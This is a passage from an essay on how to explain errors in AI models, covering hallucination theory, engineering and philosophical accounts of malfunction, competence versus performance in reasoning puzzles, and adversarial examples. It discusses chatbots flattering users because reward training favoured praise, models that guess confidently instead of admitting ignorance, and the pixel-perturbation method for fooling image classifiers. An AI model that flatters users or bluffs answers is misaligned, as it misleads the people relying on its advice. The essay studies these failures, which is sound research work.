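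The theorem's minimum applies only to well-calibrated models, which in practice are mostly those that have only been pre-trained. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated. Developers could therefore use post-training to make models admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is 90 per cent, a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only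 if the model is more than 90 per cent sure.

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for its Gemini 4 Argon. A year earlier, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the firm has since removed the easiest questions, so the two years are not strictly comparable. The spread confirms that frequent guessing is avoidable, but it does not show that scoring rules cause it, because these companies train their models differently in many other ways.

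All this is consistent with the one-process view as far as training goes. Fitting a model to its text makes it right about Einstein's birthday, which appears often, and wrong about Kalai's. But the model may still do different things when it answers the two questions, just as a student with a single education may remember one date in an exam and bluff about another. The theorem treats a language model as a list of probabilities, so it doesn't show whether recalling and bluffing use the same parts of the network.

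### A standard from outside

Polanyi objected to accounts of this kind because causes that apply equally to right and wrong inferences cannot distinguish between them. That is true, but an explanation can take its causes from the system and its standard of correctness from elsewhere. The snow rule does not need to establish whether "wolf" was the right answer for a given photograph, because the tester knows which animal was in it.

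The theory of hallucination works in the same way. Kalai and colleagues allow almost any division of statements into valid ones and errors, as long as everything in the training text counts as valid. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can contain, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it can produce a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The mathematics requires only a definite division between valid statements and errors, so it doesn't matter that this one fails as a definition of truth.

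The reply to Polanyi needs a qualification for learned models, because the training labels are a standard that also helps determine the weights. Still, a classifier can match every training label and later fail. In the training pictures that Ribeiro and colleagues chose, every wolf and no other animal appeared with snow, so the labels fitted the rule "has snow" as well as the rule "is a wolf". When a tester later marks the classifier wrong for calling a husky in the snow a wolf, she relies on a distinction that those labels did not draw.

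### Why this input and not a similar one

For the snow classifier, the one-process view explains individual mistakes as well as the general pattern. The classifier got one dog wrong and another right because the first was standing in snow. This explanation is available only because somebody has found the rule the classifier uses. Without that rule, saying "the same process produced both" means little more than the undisputed fact that the weights were the same both times.

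The statistical results do not provide such a rule. The theorem about birthdays gives a minimum number of errors but does not identify them, and it cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a date in July on one attempt and a date in June on another. There may be no interesting explanation, because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory they see mostly describes averages and other summary statistics, much as the physics of gases does not follow each molecule. Such a theory might predict a model's error rate before training without explaining why the model produced a particular sentence.

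Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's scores for "Sara" and "Courtney" directly, so its mistake came from something in the sentence and not from a random choice. Their experiment with "snack" suggests that the object word was often the cause, but 30 of the 137 failures remained after they replaced the information from that word. To explain those, someone would have to find what else in the sentence caused them.

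## The view that failure is explained by function

A mechanic knows that pressing a car's brake pedal should turn on the brake lights. If they stay dark, she can check the bulbs and the switch that connects the pedal to them without tracing every current in the car. If the lights are on when nobody is braking, she checks the switch first. Her explanation names a part and what it failed to do. People who generalise from cases like this agree with Mach that one mechanism produces both successes and failures, but they add that explaining a failure also requires a claim about what some part is for.

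Van Eck (2015), in *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science*, takes the stop-light example from a method engineers use to diagnose faults. Engineers using this method describe each function by a trigger (pressing the pedal), an expected effect (lit lamps) and a purpose (warning the driver behind). They leave out the workings of the pedal lever and the heat the lamps give off. Engineers who take a product apart to learn how it works need far more detail. Their diagram of an electric screwdriver follows electricity, heat, noise and the force of the user's hand from one component to the next. If the screwdriver then stops driving screws, most of the diagram is useless for explaining why, because most of it is also true of a working screwdriver. The relevant difference is that the broken one no longer converts electricity into torque.

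This view nearly reverses Polanyi's, on which a machine's purpose explains why it works and physics explains why it breaks. Someone who doesn't know what an electric screwdriver is for can still work out how its motor turns its shaft. She needs to know its purpose only when the shaft stops, because it then matters which of the machine's many effects somebody was counting on. The word "function" also adds little to an explanation of why factories make screwdrivers, since it is enough to say that people want to drive screws and screwdrivers drive them.

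The reversal is only partial. Polanyi had also said that physics alone cannot identify a breakdown, and the diagnostic method only narrows the search. Van Eck notes that engineers who have found the failing part then turn to more detailed models of it. They might discover a corroded contact, which is the sort of cause Polanyi had in mind. But the corrosion explains the dark lamps only because current has to pass through that contact to light them, which also helps explain why the lamps normally work.

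### Where the "ought" comes from

A mechanic who says that the lamps ought to be lit is doing more than predicting that they will be. The philosopher Peter Kroes thought that this set explanations of machines apart from explanations in physics. His *Technological Explanations* (1998) discusses the Newcomen engine, which pumped water out of mines from about 1712. Steam fills a cylinder below a piston, and a spray of cold water condenses it. The air outside then pushes the piston down into the partial vacuum, and a beam attached to the piston lifts the pump rods. This explains how the engine can drive a pump, but it doesn't imply that the engine is for driving pumps. If the engine is for driving pumps, then it ought to drive them. Kroes added in *Technical Functions as Dispositions* (2001) that such "ought" statements make sense about functions but not about physical dispositions. A chemist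 would be surprised if a lump of sugar didn't dissolve in tea, but she wouldn't think the sugar had failed to do what it ought to do.

If a function involves an "ought", it seems that any explanation of it must involve one too. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, replies that this confuses two tasks, establishing what a thing is for and explaining how its structure enables it to do that. Structure alone can't establish what a thing is for. An electric guitar's structure explains both how a musician can play a tune on it and how he can smash a loudspeaker with it. Playing tunes is the function only because of facts about the people who design and use guitars. The "ought" in an explanation of how the guitar works can come from those facts, and the rest of the explanation can be ordinary physics.

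For the facts about people, De Ridder relies on a theory by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. Roughly, a person may ascribe a function to an object if she has good reason to believe that it can do the job when used according to a plan, and if its designers chose it for that job and passed on the plan. She need not be right, so if a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from her phone, she can still say that the phone is for talking to people. But once she discovers the joke, she no longer believes that the phone can do this, so under the theory she could no longer ascribe that function to it, which is absurd. De Ridder therefore amends the theory to require only that she believe the phone should be able to do the job.

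On this view, whether an artifact ought to work depends largely on its designers. De Ridder compares a car that will not start one morning with a child who will not fall asleep in it, though the sound of driving has always worked before. Past experience supports both expectations, but he has stronger grounds for saying that the car ought to start, because he can assume that competent engineers built it to do so and had good reasons to think it would.

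For a learned model, that assumption holds only in part. OpenAI's engineers could learn from tests that GPT-2 small was good at predicting words, but they had no beliefs about what any particular attention head would do. If the "ought" comes from designers, we can say that the model ought to predict well, but not that a certain head ought to have sent a stronger signal against the name "Courtney". The explanation by function would then apply only to the whole model, whereas the mechanic's explanation was useful because it went down to a single part, the switch.

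### Why a copy of a program cannot malfunction

Programmers design the parts of ordinary software, yet some philosophers deny that a copy of a program can malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, first distinguish dysfunction from misfunction. An object dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can reasonably expect of its type, like a cracked windscreen wiper or a starter motor with a few teeth missing. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. For example, one manufacturer's ovens cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor because they had no heat shield. Floridi and colleagues count this as a malfunction caused by poor design. They use the word more broadly than the strict sense allows, since each oven worked as built.

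Petrol cars also do harm, but Floridi and colleagues did not call their pollution a misfunction as long as drivers had no comparable car that avoided it. They thought this might change as cleaner cars became available at similar prices, which would mean that an old car could begin to misfunction because of what other manufacturers were selling.

Floridi and colleagues then compare a screwdriver with a short program that calculates factorials (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6). A designer can get either product wrong, by giving the screwdriver a tip that fits no screw or by writing "add" for "multiply" in the program. But a factory can also make one bad screwdriver from a good design, and we can tell what the bad one ought to do by comparing it with others of the same model. Every copy of the program contains the same instructions, so one copy can be less reliable than the rest only if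 the computer running it is faulty, and then the fault is the computer's. If the programmer wrote "add" for "multiply", every copy adds correctly, and the error is the programmer's.

They say the same of a 2008 update to the game EVE Online. Its programmers had used the name of a file that Windows needs to start, and the update left thousands of computers unable to start. Every copy of the update had this effect, so there was no normal copy for comparison. They allow at most that a whole program can misfunction compared with a possible rival that does the same job without the side effect, and they attribute even that to poor design.

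This result depends on what one compares the copy with. *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) quotes the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's definition, on which an artefact malfunctions when a competent person tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions it was designed for, and it fails to perform that function. The adding program then malfunctions almost every time (multiplying 2 by 2 is an exception), because Baker compares it with what the designer intended. The stricter definition is still useful for telling whether a new copy would fix the problem. Another screwdriver of the same model will fix the problem of a bad screwdriver, but reinstalling the program will not make it multiply.

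Another objection is that programmers do not control everything their software depends on. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, have some sympathy with this objection but point out that it can only shift the blame. In the EVE Online case, people who raise it end up blaming the programmers of Windows for letting the update delete the file.

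Copies of GPT-2 small resemble copies of the factorial program. Every sound copy ranks "Courtney" above "Sara", and downloading the model again will not help. Training complicates the comparison. Suppose the same training program is run on the same text five times, with different random starting weights each time. If four of the resulting models answer the Sara sentence correctly and one doesn't, that one closely resembles a bad screwdriver made from a good design. Whether it counts as dysfunctional depends on whether the five models belong to one type. Such cases can arise in practice, since Buda and colleagues mention that models with equally good test results can contradict each other on individual cases.

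### A model without a specification

In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", and the name of the Russian foreign minister as "sad little horse". It had picked this up from the language some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) imagines a class arguing about whether this was a real error. One pupil says it was not, because the program had followed its learning algorithm. Another replies that the specification must have been to translate accurately, which the first pupil dismisses as a marketing slogan. A third suggests that the answer depends on the repair. If Google changed the algorithm, the designers had made a mistake, but if it only removed some text from the training data, they had not. A classmate finds it strange that nobody could classify the error until Google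 had decided how to fix it.

Buda and colleagues think that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, because its behaviour comes from training. They therefore treat the training data, the training program and the learned model as a single system, so that bad data count as a flaw in the system rather than an unlucky input to it.

This system can have three kinds of error, including design errors and prediction errors. Design errors lie in the data or the training program, as when a developer omits a setting that the program needs. A prediction error is a mismatch between the model's answer and the truth. Buda and colleagues consider prediction errors inevitable, partly because a model learns only an approximation from its examples and partly because its inputs leave out things that affect the right answer. For example, two patients may have identical medical records when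 only one is ill, and a model that gives one diagnosis per record must be wrong about one of them. They also cite a theorem that all classifiers do equally well on average across all possible datasets. This is weaker support, since most possible datasets contain no pattern and nobody wants to classify them.

An error of justification is a right answer for the wrong reason, such as correctly calling an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it. Buda and colleagues count this as an error because the snow is not a good reason for the answer. They think such errors matter most in science, where people want to know what supports a result as well as the result itself.

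Saying what makes a reason wrong is harder. In another example from Buda and colleagues, a system that classifies faces as male or female might correctly label a man with feminine features as male, although its training data contain only men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. They regard this answer as hardly justified, because the training data do not support it. By that test, the snow rule in the experiment with wolves and huskies was thoroughly justified, because it fitted every training picture. The training data therefore cannot be the standard in both cases. Snow is a bad reason because people want the classifier to use the animal's features, so the judgment depends on what the classifier is for.

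Errors of justification are a problem for the view that successes and failures need different vocabularies. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background reaches every answer for a bad reason, including the many it gets right. A better classifier that uses the coat and snout may still mistake an unusually wolf-like husky for a wolf, even if nothing is wrong with its reasons. Sorting explanations by outcome would separate the snow classifier's correct answer about a wolf in snow from its wrong answer about a wolf on grass, although the same rule explains both. It would also group the error about the wolf on grass with the error about the wolf-like husky, although the two have different explanations.

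### What a flattering chatbot is for

A part of a model can malfunction only if it is for something. Wang and colleagues assigned functions of a sort, such as copying a name to the output, to attention heads in GPT-2 small. These are role functions, the contributions that parts make to something the whole system does. Van Eck quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins's definition, by which the heart functions as a pump if it can pump and its pumping helps explain how the circulation carries food and oxygen. A heart too diseased to pump would then not have that function, so its failure to pump would not count as a malfunction.

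Ruth Millikan criticised Cummins on this point, and she and Karen Neander defined function by history instead. On their account, called the selected-effects theory, a heart's function is to pump because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, so a diseased heart still has that function. If training were a kind of selection, the theory would help to explain malfunctions in learned models, but a model's function might then differ from what its designers intended or what its users need.

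Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she plans to spend her savings on an umbrella shop in a desert town, and it calls the plan brilliant. ChatGPT flattered its users in a similar way for a time in 2025. If the designers meant the chatbot to give honest advice, it has failed to do what they made it to do.

The selected-effects theory may give the opposite answer. Philosophers who explain thought in terms of functions usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they allow selection by processes similar to natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as such a process. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and the function of a pattern of weights is whatever it contributes to that reduction.

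Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious. They are surer that training resembles learning than that it involves the relevant kind of selection. One reason for doubt is that natural selection works on a population whose members differ, while training usually adjusts a single set of weights. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a way to avoid this problem by counting learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right, alongside natural selection and whatever helps an organism persist. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers how these three processes might apply to language models.

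Developers often train a chatbot on feedback in two steps. They first train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict how workers will rate the chatbot's answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If the workers tended to prefer flattering answers, this training strengthened flattery, and a chatbot that praises the umbrella shop is doing what training selected it to do, so it is not malfunctioning, just as a healthy heart is not. This is so even if the workers' written instructions told them to prefer honesty, because the training followed the ratings they gave.

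The woman with the umbrella shop needs somebody to tell her that it will fail, so by the standard of her needs the chatbot has failed. Someone who shows it a poem written for a friend's birthday may need only encouragement. Buda and colleagues give users some authority over what counts as correct. They describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, who made digital paintings in the spreadsheet program Excel. Nobody had designed Excel for this, but Buda and colleagues count an unforeseen use as an error only if the specification explicitly forbids it. On their account, a system is fully correct when the demands of everyone involved converge. The demands on the flattering chatbot do not converge, so it is not fully correct, but this does not settle whose demands should prevail.

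Selection does not completely determine the function either. Mach's frog snatched at a scrap of cloth. Its ancestors survived because they caught flies, and most of the small moving things around them were flies. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the function of a frog's snatching is to catch flies or small moving things, and the frog made a mistake only on the first reading. Similarly, training might have selected a chatbot for getting high scores from the reward model, for pleasing people or for giving good answers. These mostly went together during training, but they don't in the umbrella shop case.

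A function can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models with Play-Doh, which its makers sold as a wallpaper cleaner before children started playing with it. The comparison applies to chatbots, which developers train further after the first stage. GPT-2 small had only that stage, so if training gave it any function, it was to predict the next word. Even so, the model did not necessarily malfunction when it preferred "Courtney". Floridi and colleagues point out that an anti-aircraft missile in good working order can miss its target, and that it dysfunctions only if it cannot hit one. Likewise, a model that picks the right name in 99 per cent of sentences has the capacity to do so. Judged by the model's function, "Courtney" is a miss, but that function does not explain why the model missed on this sentence.

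### Getting the world wrong

Shea can explain individual failures as the result of misrepresentation. He treats thoughts as physical states that are about things, and one of his examples is working out how much pasta to cook from the number of guests and the 150 grams each will eat. If he expects four people and four come, his 600 grams are enough, and his correct estimate helps explain why. If six come, he is 300 grams short. He reasoned in the same way and cooked the same amount, so his wrong estimate of the number of guests helps explain the shortfall.

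So correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. This is a shared-terms view, because the same kind of internal state appears in both explanations and only its accuracy differs. It still needs functions, since these determine what counts as success. In a reply to critics, Shea gives the example of people with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they misrepresent the world so radically. But when a brain injury changes what someone does, he explains the behaviour by the properties of the physical states that carry the content, not by what those states are about. Polanyi's corroded metal is a similar case.

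Anthropic's experiment on the capital of Texas fits this pattern well. The California features that researchers swapped in explain Claude's answer "Sacramento" the same way the Texas features explain "Austin". But the researchers produced the mistake themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's ordinary mistakes arise this way.

Some philosophers doubt that a language model's features are about places at all. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that a model is pre-trained to predict missing words, and it is hard to get from this task to a function that concerns the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that human ratings could supply such a function, because workers rank the answers by explicit norms. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), however, argues that features in pre-trained models represent which words tend to occur together,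 and that further training redirects them towards what people believe. If that is right, a chatbot that repeats a popular myth may have represented what people believe quite accurately, in which case misrepresentation would not explain why its answer is false.

The praise for the umbrella shop could therefore have several explanations. The chatbot may have misrepresented the plan as a good one. It may have represented the plan as hopeless and praised it anyway, because training rewarded praise. Or it may have represented only how much the woman liked her plan, and done so accurately. Researchers could try to find out by changing the features that lead to the praise, as Anthropic did with Texas. But if a feature were active both for sound plans and for plans their creators liked, researchers would still have to decide whether its function was to represent soundness or liking before they could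 say it had misrepresented anything.

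## The view that failures are interference with a real ability

A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan may be unable to judge business plans, or it may be able to judge them and something else produced the praise. Linguists and psychologists often face the same choice with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it on a particular occasion. Most English speakers get lost in "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was stale". They easily follow "The cheese the mouse ate was stale", and the longer sentence is built by applying the same rule again. With a pencil and a minute, they can work out who ate what. On Chomsky's account, they know the rule, but their memory is too limited to apply it twice at once.

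Explanations of this kind treat success and failure differently. A linguist credits knowledge of grammar when someone understands the short sentence, but blames memory, distraction or tiredness when she misunderstands the long one. Yet understanding the short sentence also takes memory, and the linguist leaves it out only because there was enough of it. Distraction fits the separate-terms view better, because it doesn't help anyone understand a sentence.

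### Fair tests

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should make similar allowances for machines. An image classifier may label a picture of coloured static as an armadillo because it has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "static" may not be on it. Firestone and a colleague had shown people pictures like this and asked them which label a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from researchers giving people and machines different tasks.

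Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. They warn that researchers wary of crediting models with human abilities too easily can make two mistakes in the opposite direction. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to conclude from every failure that the system lacks the ability. For example, people once outperformed language models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

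The other mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a success because the system reached it by unfamiliar means. Claude's two-path way of adding 36 and 59 differs from the method children learn at school. By Millière and Rathkopf's test, this doesn't matter if the method also works on new sums, which a table of memorised sums would not. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers overlook people's slips in grammar but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model.

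Several things can hide a model's ability. The test may demand an extra skill. A small model asked which of two sentences is more grammatical may choose the wrong one even though it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the similar example of a model that cannot answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format but may still assign the right answer a higher probability. A model may also have too little computation to show its ability. One experimental network was given a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars and asked which were too big. It chose the jars after a few rounds of processing and the sticks after more.

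The clearest case of interference is in small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues found that a network could contain a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered. Its score on new sums improved later in training as the memorised answers faded. The researchers had found both the ability and the obstacle inside the network, which researchers can rarely do with a large model.

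### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it is to tell a missing ability from a hidden one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

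The measure of difficulty was *N*, the number of disks, pairs, blocks or pieces of each colour. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least $2^N - 1$ moves, and Checkers Jumping needs $(N+1)^2 - 1$. A program checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) nearly every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to about zero. In River Crossing they mostly failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

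In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests had caused the failures. A move takes about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to write down, so a 13-disk solution would not fit in the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. Apple also marked the models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

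In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the critic Gary Marcus dismissed Lawsen's reply as error-ridden and written as a joke. Claude had written most of it, Lawsen had run only a few trials, and its first version overestimated how much text the models had to produce. But Lawsen was right about River Crossing. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity, which is five pairs for a boat that holds three.

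Apple's revised paper leaves out these cases and the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks, but the collapse remains because it began on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have reached its token limit. Lawsen suggested that models stop early to keep their answers short, and one model had written that it was doing so. That would explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi without reaching the token limit.

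The short programs also do not settle whether a model has a real ability to solve the Tower of Hanoi, because such programs are common in textbooks and online and the model could write one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues compared letting a model use such programs to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

### Slips that add up

In the Tower of Hanoi, a collapse in accuracy can also result from rare slips, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Someone who knew the method perfectly but slipped at random once in every thousand moves would solve eight disks 77 per cent of the time, ten disks 36 per cent and twelve disks less than 2 per cent. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found abrupt falls in accuracy across nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini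 3 Pro. They took this as evidence that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. For the Tower of Hanoi, at least, the abruptness is weak evidence, since a careful person's accuracy would fall similarly.

Independent slips do not fit Apple's results well, however. A solver who succeeds 97 per cent of the time with five disks should still succeed about 78 per cent of the time with eight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came nowhere near that. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that errors build up instead. At each step the model should use only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small inaccuracies accumulate until they push the output over to a wrong token. Their formula for the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* amounts to

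$$a = P\left(Z_1^2 + \dots + Z_q^2 < \frac{q}{r\,c^2}\right)$$

where *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, and each *Z* is a random error drawn from a standard bell curve. As *c* grows, the limit on the right shrinks, so accuracy stays close to 1 for short tasks and then drops.

To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 a simple algorithm and labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed, following the two-parameter curve. Such a curve can fit many kinds of decline, so a further experiment is more persuasive. If models attend to the wrong digits in long multiplications, marking each digit with its place should help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a prompt that did this, outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

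Other researchers have tried giving the model one move at a time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the text, though written-out reasoning reduces this effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and takes a vote on each. It completed more than a million steps without an error, about as many steps as 20 disks require.

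Voting works only if the model is usually right. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that models met this condition in the Tower of Hanoi but not in Checkers Jumping, where GPT-5.2 and the older o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 never finished the puzzle by voting on single moves. When made to work out eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, it finished every time. It also solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 pieces of each colour, which take 323 moves, whereas the models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves. GPT-5.2 had help from the outside program and a strategy in the prompt, but it still had to produce every move.

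Companies have released much stronger models since these experiments, so today's limits are probably higher than the sizes at which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed. Models that can run code also don't need to write out every step. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models got 1 per cent of long step-by-step computations right without tools and 88 per cent with them.

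Part of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning. Apple found that models failed after receiving the algorithm, and so did Raju and Netrapalli. Apple concluded that the models are bad at following logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli concluded that reasoning was not the problem. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing an unbroken series of valid moves, which makes every slip a failure of reasoning. A follower of Chomsky would call the same slip a failure of performance. More puzzle results cannot decide between these definitions, although they can show which changes prevent the slips.

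### Success without the ability

Researchers also discount some successes. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the newer one. This suggests that some of the 2024 questions were in the training data, which would give the models undeserved credit, as seeing an exam beforehand would give a student.

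*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that a model can answer new questions correctly and still lack the concept being tested. Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few good questions will catch most of those misunderstandings. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and still pass. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme. The researchers found similar mismatches between defining a concept and using it in game theory and psychology.

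Someone who believes in hidden abilities could argue that GPT-4o may have had the concept, since it defined the scheme and spotted the mistake, and that something went wrong when it chose the word. The three answers fit this reading, on which the bad rhyme is misleading, as well as they fit the view of Mancoridis and colleagues that the correct definition is.

### Ruling out excuses

The obvious objection is that this view can be used to excuse any failure. A man who claims to bend spoons with his mind can blame each failure on the presence of a sceptic. To prevent such excuses, researchers should name the interfering factor beforehand, remove it and see whether the ability appears. For GPT-4o's bad rhyme, if they suspect that the model has trouble getting the sound of a word from its spelling, they could supply the pronunciations and see whether it chooses a word that rhymes.

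Some excuses offered in the dispute over the puzzles failed this test. Critics had blamed the collapse on randomness in how chatbots pick words, but DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Apple turned the randomness off. Raju and Netrapalli's place markers did better on the test, because they followed from a specific account of what was going wrong and improved the results.

Help that removes an obstacle must not also do the task. A test of whether someone understands long division can allow pencil and paper, but not a calculator. A system without the ability should therefore still fail when given the same help. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a case where this is hard to judge. Models that could continue patterns of letters did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and defenders replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new order. Letting the models count with a program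 would be fair if the program only counted, but not if it also worked out the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues' "snack" experiment on GPT-2 small meets part of this condition. In most of the failures, the model found the right name once the information from the original object word was gone. Millière and Rathkopf would also ask whether the failure comes from parts of the network that do not normally contribute to success. The "snack" result does not settle this, because the object word might act through the same attention heads that usually pick the right name.

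## The view that AI errors need concepts of their own

Some errors of learned models are neither breakdowns, like a burst boiler, nor mistakes that people can easily imagine making, like getting lost in a long sentence. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) describes a photograph of a panda in which researchers made changes too small for people to see. An image classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. No person would have made this mistake, and an engineer would find no damage in the classifier to explain it. Nor was it a slip that a second try might correct, because the classifier would give the same answer every time.

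Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the score for the wrong label. She changes every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats this until the label changes. Researchers commonly limit the change in each colour value to at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

The errors are stranger still when the attacker starts from random static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, adjusted static until a classifier was more than 90 per cent confident that it showed, say, a cat. Each image had 3,072 numbers, and the images the classifier accepted as cats varied in about 3,060 independent ways, while real photographs of cats varied in only about ten. Almost any image is therefore close to something the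 classifier would call a cat. Across 18 classifiers, the ones harder to fool accepted a less varied set of images, but even the best accepted a set far more varied than real photographs.

This is the strongest case for new concepts, because it suggests that the classifier never had the category "cat". But the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs of cats, and people would also recognise a cat in many images that nobody has photographed, such as a cat behind faint static. Human vision may have similar weaknesses. Buckner cites an experiment in which altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly.

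### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers at first took adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a classifier, for bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) describe earlier explanations that attributed them to chance quirks of the training pictures or to the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Researchers were surprised to find that a picture altered to fool one classifier often fooled others too, and that these even gave the same wrong label. If chance quirks were the cause, the picture should have fooled only the classifier it was meant for.

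Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations contained patterns that actually help to tell objects apart. (They call these patterns "features", meaning patterns in the pictures, not in a model's activity.) To test this, they took small photographs in ten categories, including dogs, frogs and trucks, and altered each one until a classifier gave it a label they had picked at random. They then gave the picture that label, so one that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures, most of which would look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary photographs. It got 63.3 per cent right, when guessing would have got 10 per cent.

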